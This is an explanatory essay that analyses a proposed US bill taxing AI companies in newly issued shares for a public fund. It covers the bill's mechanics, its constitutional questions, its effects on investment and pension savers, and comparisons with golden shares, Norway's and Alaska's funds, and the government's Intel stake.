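A "50% tax in stock" could mean that a company issues new shares equal to half of its existing ones, or that the fund ends up owning half of the company. Larch, the imaginary AI company, has 1,000 million shares. If it issued 500 million new shares to the fund, the fund would own only a third of the new total of 1,500 million. For the fund to own half, Larch would have to issue 1,000 million new shares.

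| New shares issued to the fund | Total afterwards | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1,500 million | 33.3% |
| 1,000 million | 2,000 million | 50% |
| 1,500 million | 2,500 million | 60% |

The second row shows what the bill requires. Immediately after the payment, the Treasury must hold 50% of all outstanding shares, and every share it receives must be newly issued. The third row applies only to a company that underpays, because the bill bases its penalty on a 60% stake.

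The company can't refuse by citing a limit on shares in its charter, because the bill overrides the charter. It also can't shrink the fund's stake by issuing more shares later, because it would have to issue one to the Treasury for each one it issued to an investor or an employee. If it bought shares back from private owners, the fund's stake would rise above 50%.

### Splitting companies in 90 days

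A company with both AI and non-AI businesses would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to separate them. The tax would then apply only to the AI company, so the public would get half of SpaceX's AI division, for example, but no shares in its rocket business. The separated AI company couldn't run or finance a non-AI business, share a director with one, or enter a joint venture with one.

Ninety days is very short. The telephone company AT&T agreed to its break-up in 1982 and took two years to complete it. The line between AI and other business is also hard to draw. Google's search engine sells advertising, which isn't AI, but it increasingly answers questions with Google's AI models. The bill leaves such problems to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

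The bill would also bar any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company, but it doesn't define "hold". If the word includes minority stakes, Amazon would have to get rid of its 14.6% of Anthropic.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered two designs. In one, the company issues the public the same mix of shares that its other investors hold. This is simple, and it gives those investors a reason to protect the value of the public's shares along with their own. In the other, the company puts its AI into a separate entity and gives the public a share of that entity. The public's stake is then only in AI, but the company has more chances to manipulate the value of what it hands over.

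Sanders's bill combines the two designs and keeps the second one's weakness. It has no rule for dividing a company's debts when the company splits into an AI business and a non-AI business. Suppose the company has $10 billion of debt. Assigning the debt to the AI business instead of the non-AI business makes the AI business worth $10 billion less and the non-AI business worth $10 billion more. The old shareholders own all of the non-AI business but only half of the AI business, so they gain $5 billion at the public's expense.

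### The commission and its votes

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The President would nominate four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Five of the seats are for people with particular backgrounds: labour, investment management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Commissioners would serve five years, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They couldn't own AI shares, and they couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

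Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, compare this body to the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates with some protection from politicians. This body's protection would be weaker when one party controls the White House and both houses of Congress. Although no party could have more than four of the seven commissioners, that party's leaders would choose the names on all seven lists, including those for the other three seats.

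The commission would have to put as many people on each company's board as its votes allowed. Founders' special shares wouldn't prevent this, because the Treasury would receive half of every class. At Anthropic, the Treasury would get a second Class F share, which would presumably cut the founders' voting power on most matters from 50.1% to about a quarter. It would also get a second Class T share, like the one that lets the company's trust elect most of the board. Both the bill and the trust are broadly meant to protect the public, but the bill has no procedure for resolving disputes, so a disagreement between the two Class T holders could paralyse the trust.

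The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill protects them, and other board members who act for the same aims, from shareholder lawsuits over lost profits. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the conservative think tank American Action Forum, objects that private shareholders would lose a basic protection. It also questions whether the bill's ban on coordinating rival companies could work when the government's directors would have the same instructions at every company. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders could at least check them for signs of coordination.

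### Where the thousand dollars would come from

Sanders's arithmetic is right. A payment of 5% from a $7 trillion fund, divided among about 342 million people, comes to roughly $1,020 each.

The $7 trillion is less certain. It implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion, but the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued half the shares in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, before Anthropic's share offering. At that value the payment would be about $365. Nobody knows what many of the taxed businesses would be worth, because the tax would fall only on AI businesses after they had separated from the rest of their companies. Microsoft's AI business, for example, has no share price of its own.

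Even a $7 trillion fund might not have the $350 billion in cash needed to pay out 5% a year. The summary says that the fund "will distribute" that share, but the bill only authorises Congress to spend that much. Congress would have to vote for the money, and it could spend it on housing or health care instead of cheques. The bill also says that no payment shall require the fund to sell its shares, so the obvious source of cash is dividends. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person, but OpenAI has no profit to pay out.

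The fund could sell shares to make up the difference. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say it could do so regularly without diluting its influence, but its influence would eventually shrink. A fund that started with 50% of a company and sold 4% of its holding each year would own about 33% after ten years. Their earlier article suggested borrowing against the shares, which would preserve the votes but add interest and serious risk if share prices crashed.

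The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value. A drop to $510 a year would matter to people who had come to rely on $1,020.

### The oyster shells

Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that a profit tax collects nothing from a company that reports losses while it grows, as many technology companies do for years. They note that Tesla paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years. A sales tax would reach a loss-making company, but it would take cash the company needs and give the public no say in the company. A company can always pay in shares, because it can issue new ones.

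Payment in shares has an unusual precedent. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, to the people whose rights it had allegedly violated. But Clearview agreed to that settlement, and it is harder to determine whether Congress can require such a payment.

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for a "taking" of private property but in practice not for a tax, since the government takes people's money every year and doesn't pay them back. So a great deal depends on whether handing over shares counts as a tax or a taking. The case for calling it a tax goes like this:

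1. Congress may tax for the general welfare without compensating anyone.
2. A tax doesn't have to be in money. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court let Maryland tax oyster businesses in empty shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay.
3. The Court regarded the shells as "ordinary articles of commerce". Shares are also ordinary articles of commerce, and financiers often treat listed ones as equivalent to cash.
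4. Nobody loses a share they already own. The company issues new ones, which merely dilute the old.

The fourth step is the weakest economically. If Larch doubled its number of shares and gave the new ones to the government for nothing, its existing owners would lose $50 billion, the same amount as if the government had taken half their shares. A court might still consider the difference in form important.

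Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves call the third step the most substantial hurdle. On one reading of the case law, the government is taxing when it demands something fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another, and taking property when it demands a specific thing. No court has decided whether shares are fungible, and it would be hard to argue that shares in OpenAI are, since the company isn't yet listed. The bill makes the problem worse by requiring newly issued shares of every class, with their voting rights, and by not letting a company pay the same value in cash.

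### A tax or a seizure

*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the mostly libertarian law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that taking half of a company is plainly a seizure. The post, which appeared before the bill's text was released, cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. It adds that calling the seizure a tax changes nothing, because otherwise the government could take over somebody's house by charging a tax payable in the right to use it.

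The post's best argument is about control. The power to decide how a thing is used is a central part of owning it, and Sanders says openly that he wants the public to have that power. Maryland's packers gave up some shells but still ran their own businesses, because shells, unlike voting shares, don't give their holder a vote for directors.

Other tests give mixed results. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite three signs of a taking: it falls on particular people instead of a broad group, concerns a particular piece of property, and serves a particular purpose instead of the general welfare. Sanders's tax would apply to every company that met a general definition, which makes it look like a tax. But it demands particular property, which is a sign of a taking. Its purpose is mixed, since the payments would help everyone while the votes are for steering one industry.

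A second constitutional danger is that the tax could count as a "direct" tax, a category that has traditionally included taxes on land. Direct taxes must be divided among the states by population. California has about 12% of Americans, so its residents could owe only about 12% of the tax, even though the state is home to many of the companies. No workable AI tax could meet that condition. The bill calls its tax an excise, a tax on an activity, because excises are exempt from the rule. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that a share tax is "likely to be viewed as a property tax" in its economic effect. They add that the rule's scope is far from certain.

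The bill would probably lose in court as written. If the judges called it a taking and ordered compensation at Sanders's own valuation, the government would owe $7 trillion, more than it collects in a year. A tax of 5% in non-voting shares, with the option of paying in cash, would be much closer to the oyster case, but it would give up the control Sanders wants. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that the government could more safely get shares through subsidies or regulatory pressure, as President Trump has done, although it criticizes that method too.

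### What investors would do

Economists have long known that a surprise tax on existing wealth can do little harm to investment, because investors have already built the thing being taxed. This holds only if people believe the tax will never be repeated. Sanders calls his tax "one-time", but it would apply to every new company that reached $200 million in AI receipts, and to every later issue of shares by companies that had already paid.

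The full tax applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A start-up with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing. If investors valued it at $4 billion, another $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion. They would be better off staying below the threshold unless they expected growth to at least double the company's value. The Windfall Clause avoids this by applying each higher rate only to the profit above a set level. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates, and the bill could adopt them.

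The tax on later shares would do more damage to companies that need a lot of capital. Suppose Larch has paid the tax. It is still worth $100 billion, but it now has 2,000 million shares at $50 each, and half of them belong to the fund. It wants $10 billion for a data centre. Without a further tax, it would sell 200 million shares at $50 and nobody would lose. Under the bill, each share it sells brings another free one for the Treasury. Let V be the company's value, I the money it raises and n the number of shares before the sale. New investors will pay only

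price = (V − I) / n

which here is $90 billion divided by 2,000 million, or $45. Larch has to sell about 222 million shares to get its $10 billion, and it gives another 222 million to the fund. The old private owners' shares fall from $50 billion to $45 billion, and the fund's rise from $50 billion to $55 billion. In effect, the private owners pay the fund 50 cents for every dollar the company raises.

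Borrowing has no such cost, so AI companies would probably borrow far more, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. They would also have reason to pay their researchers in cash instead of shares.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a tax paid in shares would reduce investment, and they expect public directors to delay some projects, but they think neither effect is as bad as the harm AI is doing. They believe the potential profits from AI would still attract investors, though they admit that any forecast is speculative. No country has taxed an industry this way, so there is little evidence to test their view.

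The larger the public's stake, the more a project must earn to attract investment. Suppose an investor will risk $1 billion only for an expected return of at least $1.5 billion. The project must then bring in $1.58 billion if the public takes a 5% stake, $1.88 billion if it takes 20%, and $3 billion if it takes 50%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote in their article that they did "not envision a controlling interest". They have since praised Sanders's 50% version for putting their idea into practice, but their reasoning about investment is much more convincing for a smaller stake.

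### Moving abroad

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive AI companies out of the United States, but the bill has rules against this. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would count as American if the American company's former owners held more than half of the foreign company. It would also count as American if its managers were mostly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. A company could avoid these rules only by doing substantial business in its new home country.

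These rules would probably stop a company from moving its legal address to Bermuda while its engineers stayed in San Francisco, but they wouldn't stop the engineers from resigning and founding a new company in Toronto. The bill's definition of an AI company isn't expressly limited to American ones, so the Toronto company might owe the tax too once it had enough sales. But American officials would find it very hard to make a Canadian company issue them shares, and even harder to make a Chinese company do so.

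Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a cash tax would hurt American companies more, because it would raise the cost of developing technology that has to compete worldwide. A share tax leaves the cash in the company. This is a fair point in the first year, but the company would later need more money, and its foreign rivals could raise money without also giving a government shares worth half the amount raised.

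### Valuing a company that nobody trades

Many taxes on wealth fail because officials and owners can't agree on what an asset is worth. Reboot, a technology publication, points out that a tax paid in new shares avoids this problem. In its example, a company with 20 billion shares issues another 300 million to the tax authority. The owners and the government can agree on that number even if they disagree about the company's value.

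This advantage makes the tax cheap to collect from companies like OpenAI. But Sanders's bill still requires valuation, because the annual payment is 5% of the fund's market value. The Treasury would value unlisted companies using a recent sale, an appraisal or some other reasonable method. A generous estimate would let Congress spend more, so the government would have a reason to accept high valuations.

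### Pension savers

The tax would dilute every shareholder equally, including people saving for retirement. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram ran an opinion piece arguing that ordinary savers would suffer more than the "oligarchs" Sanders attacks. Axios raised the same concern about public pension funds.

A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,500 for each person in the country, while the tax would halve the value of a saver's AI shares. So a person with less than about $41,000 in AI shares, or a family of four with less than about $164,000, would gain in principle, and those with more would lose. Most Americans own far less than that, which supports Bearer-Friend and Polcz's claim that the tax would mainly fall on those best able to pay.

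The calculation assumes that share prices don't fall for other reasons and that everyone benefits equally from the fund. It also ignores timing. A 68-year-old who lost $30,000 of savings would get back about $1,000 a year and might not live long enough to break even.

Public pension funds have a different problem because they have promised fixed pensions. New York State's fund has about 43% of its assets in listed shares. If a third of those shares were in taxed companies, the fund would lose around 7% of its assets, and taxpayers or public employees would have to make up the difference. The bill has no exemption for pension funds, and one would be awkward to design because new shares dilute all existing shares equally. Congress could instead compensate the pension funds from the new fund's income, but that would leave less for everyone else.

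### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced the bill without a cosponsor. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day and had taken no further action by August (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted support within the industry for the general idea. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

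It has had some political effect anyway. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, Sam Altman met Sanders soon after the announcement and supported some public ownership in principle, but not 50%. Altman and Trump then indicated that they were working on a voluntary version. The two professors consider this dangerous. They expect a private deal to give the public non-voting shares, or only a cut of the revenue, in exchange for undisclosed favours, and they point out that a later administration could cancel it.

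They also argue that AI companies should prefer a law because laws are predictable. Their example of unpredictable government action is the sudden order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. But the bill wouldn't limit the powers behind such an order, so a company could lose half of its shares and still receive another one.

### Compared with voluntary gifts

A tax paid in shares would apply even to companies that never volunteer any, and it would take far more from those that do. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at the offering price, and half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at its March valuation. Each stake would be ten times as large as a 5% gift. The public would also get voting rights, which neither company has promised.

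The gifts have the advantage of being possible now. If the bill had a 10% chance of becoming law and surviving in court, its expected yield from Anthropic would be the same 5% that the company has already set aside. Its chances look lower than that. But this comparison overstates the gift's value, since Anthropic still owns the fund.

The two methods would also interfere with each other. If the bill passed, it would halve every shareholder's stake, including those of Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation would lose about $70 billion, based on the value of its shares at the end of 2025.

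## What public shareholders can and cannot do

Half of Anthropic or OpenAI would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but what the public could do with it would depend on company law, the terms of the shares and who votes them. Governments already own parts of many companies. Large public funds have often made good money from their shares but have seldom changed what a company does. Governments that did change a company's decisions mostly used other means, such as loans, grants and vetoes.

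### What 5%, 10%, a third or half of the votes can do

Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are all Delaware corporations. In Delaware, even the owner of a single share has the right to inspect company records and sue directors, though in 2025 the state limited inspection mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies block lawsuits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of up to 3%.

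A 5% shareholder gets no new powers under Delaware law, though federal law requires it to disclose a stake above 5%, and executives will usually take its calls. Some companies' rules let a 10% shareholder call a special meeting of shareholders. A shareholder with a third of the votes can block any decision for which the charter requires a two-thirds majority, but few important decisions need one, because Delaware's default for a merger or a charter change is a simple majority. If this shareholder also has real power over management, Delaware law may treat it as a controlling shareholder, who owes duties to the other owners.

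A holder with just over half of the votes can normally elect all the directors and can dismiss them at any time, unless they serve staggered terms. A holder with exactly half can block any proposal but can't pass one if every other shareholder opposes it. Sanders's bill would put the public fund in this position.

In practice, some shareholders never vote, so a fund needs less support than these figures suggest. Let s be the fund's stake and t the fraction of the other shares whose owners vote. The fund wins an ordinary vote if the part of the other voters on its side is larger than

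1/2 − s / (2 × t × (1 − s))

A merger is harder to pass, because it needs more than half of all the shares, including those whose owners stay at home. If the fund opposes a merger, the part of the other voters who must support it is more than

1 / (2 × t × (1 − s))

The table assumes that owners of three-quarters of the other shares vote.

| Fund's stake | Other voters it needs to win an ordinary vote | Other voters a merger needs if the fund opposes it |
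|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 42.6% | 74% |
| One-third | 16.7% | Even 100% is not enough |
| Half | None | Even 100% is not enough |

So a 10% stake helps in a close vote but makes almost no difference in a lopsided one. These figures apply only to companies with one vote per share. Most of them would be irrelevant at Anthropic or SpaceX, because the founders hold special voting shares.

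Votes also matter only if shareholders have a real choice to make. Under Delaware's default rule, a candidate for director who has no opponent can win with a single vote. Shareholder proposals are mostly advisory, so a fund that wanted to stop the release of an AI model would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which takes months.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a single share with a veto over a list of decisions. When Britain sold state companies such as Rolls-Royce in the 1980s, it kept golden shares so that foreign buyers couldn't take the companies over without the government's consent. The holder doesn't need a large stake in the company or any right to its profits. But the veto only works if the holder is willing to use it. Britain had a golden share in the carmaker Jaguar, and waived it in 1989 so that Ford could buy the company.

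The United States took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. The company needs the government's consent to reduce or delay about $11 billion of promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants early. The government can also name one director. The share pays no dividend. U.S. Steel's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

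Three months later, U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there but planned to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reportedly told the chief executive that Trump would use his veto, and the company reversed its decision. No 10% shareholder could have forced that reversal so quickly. It is harder to say whether it was good for the public, since the threat of a veto made the company run a plant it had wanted to idle, in a state with many voters who cared about it. In December 2025, U.S. Steel said it would also restart a blast furnace there, citing demand from customers, so keeping the plant running may not have been much of a burden.

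An AI company could issue a similar share, giving its holder a veto over a list of actions. These might include releasing a model that had failed an agreed safety test, or moving a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) to another country. The holder could block such actions before they caused harm, whereas ordinary shareholder votes seldom come early enough. But the holder couldn't use the veto to make the company do safety research or share its profits, and it could have helped prevent OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face only if the list also covered dangerous tests.

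The company's owners would have to agree to give the government a golden share. Nippon Steel agreed because the government could block its purchase of U.S. Steel. The government has less bargaining power over a company that needs nothing from it, so it has reason to ask when an AI company wants something, such as permission for a merger or a large federal contract.

### Norway's fund

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is the largest public shareholder in the world, with about 1.5% of all listed shares. Under its rules, it cannot hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company or invest in Norwegian companies. Its manager, part of Norway's central bank, votes at around 11,000 shareholder meetings a year and publishes its votes five days in advance. It votes with the company's board on about 95% of resolutions.

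The fund does oppose boards when it strongly disagrees with them. In November 2025 it held a little over 1% of Tesla and voted against a pay plan that could give Elon Musk shares worth about $1 trillion. More than 75% of the votes supported the plan. Publishing its vote in advance lets the fund influence other investors, so it has somewhat more weight than its stake alone provides, but not enough to defeat the Tesla plan.

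Norway's sovereign wealth fund can sell its shares in a company whose behaviour it finds unacceptable. An ethics council recommends exclusions and the central bank decides. The fund has excluded well over a hundred companies, many of them for making tobacco or nuclear weapons or for relying on coal. An exclusion keeps Norwegians from profiting from something they object to and embarrasses the company, but the fund gives up its vote and another investor gets the shares.

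The fund's size has started to limit even this. In August 2025 it excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the US State Department complained. That November, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions until a commission had reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the American technology giants, which make up a large part of its value. This is probably the most relevant episode in the fund's history for anyone who wants the public to own AI companies, because parliament found the shares too valuable to risk having to sell, even though the fund held only a small percentage of each company and Norway isn't their main regulator.

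### Alaska's dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund invests at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties, mostly outside Alaska, and is worth around $80 billion. It has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. When OpenAI's executives discussed giving the government a stake in the company, they suggested a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*.

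Alaska's dividend works well for getting money to people. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states where employment had followed the same path before the payments began. They found no fall in the proportion of people with jobs, and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work.

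Alaska's dividend has worked less well as a promise. In 2016, with oil prices low and the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and the next year Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending, even though state law already set a formula for it. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full amount, and legislators have fought over the figure nearly every year since.

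| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

After inflation, Alaska's 2025 dividend was worth about 70% less than its first. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments, so politicians who need money for schools take it from the dividend. An AI fund would face the same pressure, and Sanders's bill also leaves the yearly payment to Congress.

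Alaska's fund has no particular influence over oil companies and wasn't meant to have any. It invested oil money in a global portfolio, so a new environmental rule that hurts drillers barely affects this year's dividend. The state's budget lacked this protection because it still relied heavily on oil.

### The government's 10% of Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would release $8.87 billion, and Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares in return, at an average price of about $20.47. Intel had already won this money as grants, so the government was in effect taking shares in exchange for money it had promised to give away.

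The government's Intel shares are ordinary voting stock. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Lutnick had told an interviewer the government would hold non-voting shares. The effect is similar, because the government must vote for the board's candidates and follow the board's recommendations on everything else. It can vote freely only on matters that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with it, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception is vague enough to cover many decisions.

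A stake like this makes managers more secure. Suppose other shareholders want to replace Intel's directors, and owners of three-quarters of the privately held shares vote. The challengers would need more than 57% of those votes if the government had to vote its 10% with the board, compared with just over half if the government had no stake.

The government also gave up some of its control over Intel. According to Intel's filing, the deal discharges the company's obligations under the main grant agreement as far as the law permits, and BetaNews reports that the government also lost its rights to reclaim money and share in profits. A government can use grant conditions to require a company to build a particular factory, but it can't require anything through a vote that always follows the board.

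The government's strongest source of influence in the deal is a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-making business within five years. At Intel's early November 2026 share price of $56.28, using the warrant would gain the government about $8.7 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's directors can still sell the factories, but they know about this cost. An AI company could issue a warrant that the public could use only if the company dropped a safety commitment. This seems more promising than a few shareholder votes, because it wouldn't depend on winning a vote.

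The stake has done very well as an investment so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that it was worth about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion by November 6. The November value is still 2.75 times what the government paid, a paper gain of about $15.5 billion, or $45 per American. In July, Trump said the government had made $60 billion or $70 billion, more than the gain at Intel's highest closing price. Intel has paid no dividend since 2024, so the public has received no income from the shares.

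Court documents suggest that the government's influence over Intel never depended on owning shares. Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign when the government owned none of the company. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes notes of a call later that month in which a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro also suggested that the administration's goodwill would help Intel, for example in its dealings with customers. According to the minutes, the directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days after the call.

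Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department over the deal, which he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, such as getting the grants immediately. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026. Even by Intel's account, the government's ability to withhold billions of dollars gave it far more power than a 10% shareholder has.

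General Motors is a similar case. The government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker during the financial crisis and received about 60% of its shares. It lost roughly $10 billion when it sold them, OPB notes, though the aim had been to save the company. The government's most dramatic intervention came before it owned the shares, when it made the chief executive resign in March 2009 as a condition of further loans.

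### Pension savers already own part of the industry

Public pension funds hold far more in AI companies than any proposed gift would provide. The Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies pensions, estimates that the 25 largest American public pension systems hold $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. Even the lower figure is more than 13 times the $42.6 billion stake that OpenAI has discussed giving the government. CalPERS, which serves California's public employees, has $65.2 billion in these companies, about a tenth of its assets. Colorado's main fund has the highest proportion, at 18.7%.

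The definition of AI-related companies is broad enough to include Apple and Tesla, and much of the exposure probably comes from funds that buy the whole market. The figures are from June 2026, before Anthropic was listed, and don't fully count investments in private companies.

Several public investors invested in Anthropic early. Zawya reports that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in three funding rounds from September 2025 onwards. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, is one of the company's largest investors and plans to keep its stake, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). McIntyre (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public in what could be a windfall*, names the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension money, as investors. Before the listing, the Danish pension company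 PKA expected a gain of 1.5 to 2 billion kroner (very roughly a quarter of a billion dollars) on its investment, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsnotering giver pensionskasse milliardgevinst* (2026).

American public employees have a stake too. Hornstein writes in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans will benefit long before anyone creates a national AI fund. WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026) gives one example. Private savers may also gain a stake. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that experts expect index funds and workplace retirement plans to buy Anthropic's shares.

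Some of the public already shares in the profits through pension funds, but unevenly. A retired teacher in Ontario has a claim, while a cleaner with no pension doesn't. Many American public pensions also pay fixed benefits, so a good year for the fund mostly reduces what taxpayers must contribute later and doesn't raise retirees' payments.

This ownership gives the public little say. Pension managers have a legal duty to earn money for their members, and each owns a small part of any one company. They could coordinate their votes at a company like Alphabet, but its founders would still outvote them.

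### Are state-owned companies worse run?

Norway and Alaska hold small stakes in companies that others control. Economists have studied majority state ownership much more than stakes like these. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed studies of privatisation around the world in *From State to Market* (2001). Some studies compared state-owned companies with similar private ones, and others followed the same companies before and after the government sold them. In most settings, companies became more efficient and more profitable after the sale. In three of the before-and-after studies, which together covered about 200 companies, average profits rose from about 9% of sales to about 13%.

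There is a lot of evidence here, but not all of it points to private ownership as the cause. Governments choose which companies to sell, and may choose those about to do well. In *State-Owned and Privately Owned Firms*, Kathryn Dewenter and Paul Malatesta (2001) compared large companies in many countries and found that private ones were clearly more profitable, after allowing for differences in size, industry and the state of the economy. But when they followed companies that governments had sold, most of the improvement had come in the three years before the sale, so governments can evidently make a company more profitable when they want to.

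Profit is also a poor measure of success for a public owner. A state railway that runs trains to small villages accepts losses to provide that service. An AI company that delayed a model for safety reasons would look inefficient in this kind of study, even if the delay prevented a disaster.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) provides the best evidence on minority stakes. It examined about a thousand purchases of shares in listed companies by state funds. Share prices rose when a state fund bought in, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. This discount was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. In the three years after the state funds invested, the companies' profitability and sales growth fell.

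The pattern suggests that investors expect political interference and demand compensation for it. They could be wrong about any particular fund. The pattern could also partly reflect which companies states choose, since a state that buys shares to rescue jobs will pick weaker ones, although the study tries to allow for this. If the pattern holds for AI companies, a fund that used its position to influence them should expect to earn less.

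### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company's value rises, and it also writes the rules that affect that value. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and computer security expert Bruce Schneier argue that this would push the government to weaken regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it isn't appropriate. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, for example, the public's stake would double in value, so they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

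Officials who worry about a public fund's losses may reject a good safety rule because they count part of its cost twice. Suppose a rule would cost AI companies $20 billion and prevent $25 billion of harm. A careful regulator would adopt it. But if a public fund owns half of the companies, officials might add the fund's $10 billion loss, which is already part of the $20 billion. The cost would then look like $30 billion, and they would reject the rule. With a 5% stake, they would add only $1 billion and still adopt it. On this reasoning, the conflict of interest is serious for a stake as large as the one in Senator Sanders's bill and modest for the one OpenAI reportedly offered.

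A government already has a similar conflict because it taxes profits. At the federal rate of 21%, the United States in effect has a claim on about a fifth of every profitable company. Owning 5% of a company's shares would raise the total to about 25%, and owning half would raise it to about 60%. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would prefer to tax data centres' energy use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or the text that AI models process. But a government that depended on either tax would also lose money if the AI industry shrank.

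A tax on the whole industry has one important advantage over public shareholding. It raises much the same amount whichever company wins, so it gives officials no reason to favour one. If the government owned a tenth of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain from sending contracts to OpenAI and delaying Anthropic's models. Share prices also react to new rules within minutes, so a president who had boasted about the fund would see its losses reported that evening, whereas a fall in tax revenue takes months to appear.

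Norway is a weaker example of the problem the essay describes than the episode with the technology companies. The essay argues that the fund's large stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The fund's record supports the first claim. But Norway's dependence on oil comes mainly from a 78% tax on petroleum profits and from the state's majority stake in Equinor, which isn't part of the fund.

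They also explain that AI billionaires might welcome a public stake because they expect favourable policies worth more than the stock they give up. That is a guess about motives, but Shapiro offered Intel something close to this exchange. OpenAI's talks took place in similar conditions. When NBC Palm Springs reported them in early July 2026, the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. A company in that position might offer shares to win approval, or a government might delay approval to get them, and an outsider would struggle to tell either from a sincere gift.

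### Remedies and what they cost

An independent board is the usual remedy for political interference. If the fund's managers have long terms and a duty to earn money for the public, a president can't easily tell them to reward a friend or punish a critic. But formal independence may not be enough. In December 2021, the trustees of Alaska's fund dismissed its chief executive, Angela Rodell, after a year of very high returns. Rodell called it political retribution, though investigators hired by the legislature found no proof that the governor had ordered it. Governors appoint the trustees, so suspicion was hard to avoid. The commission in Sanders's bill would have the same weakness whenever one party held the presidency and Congress.

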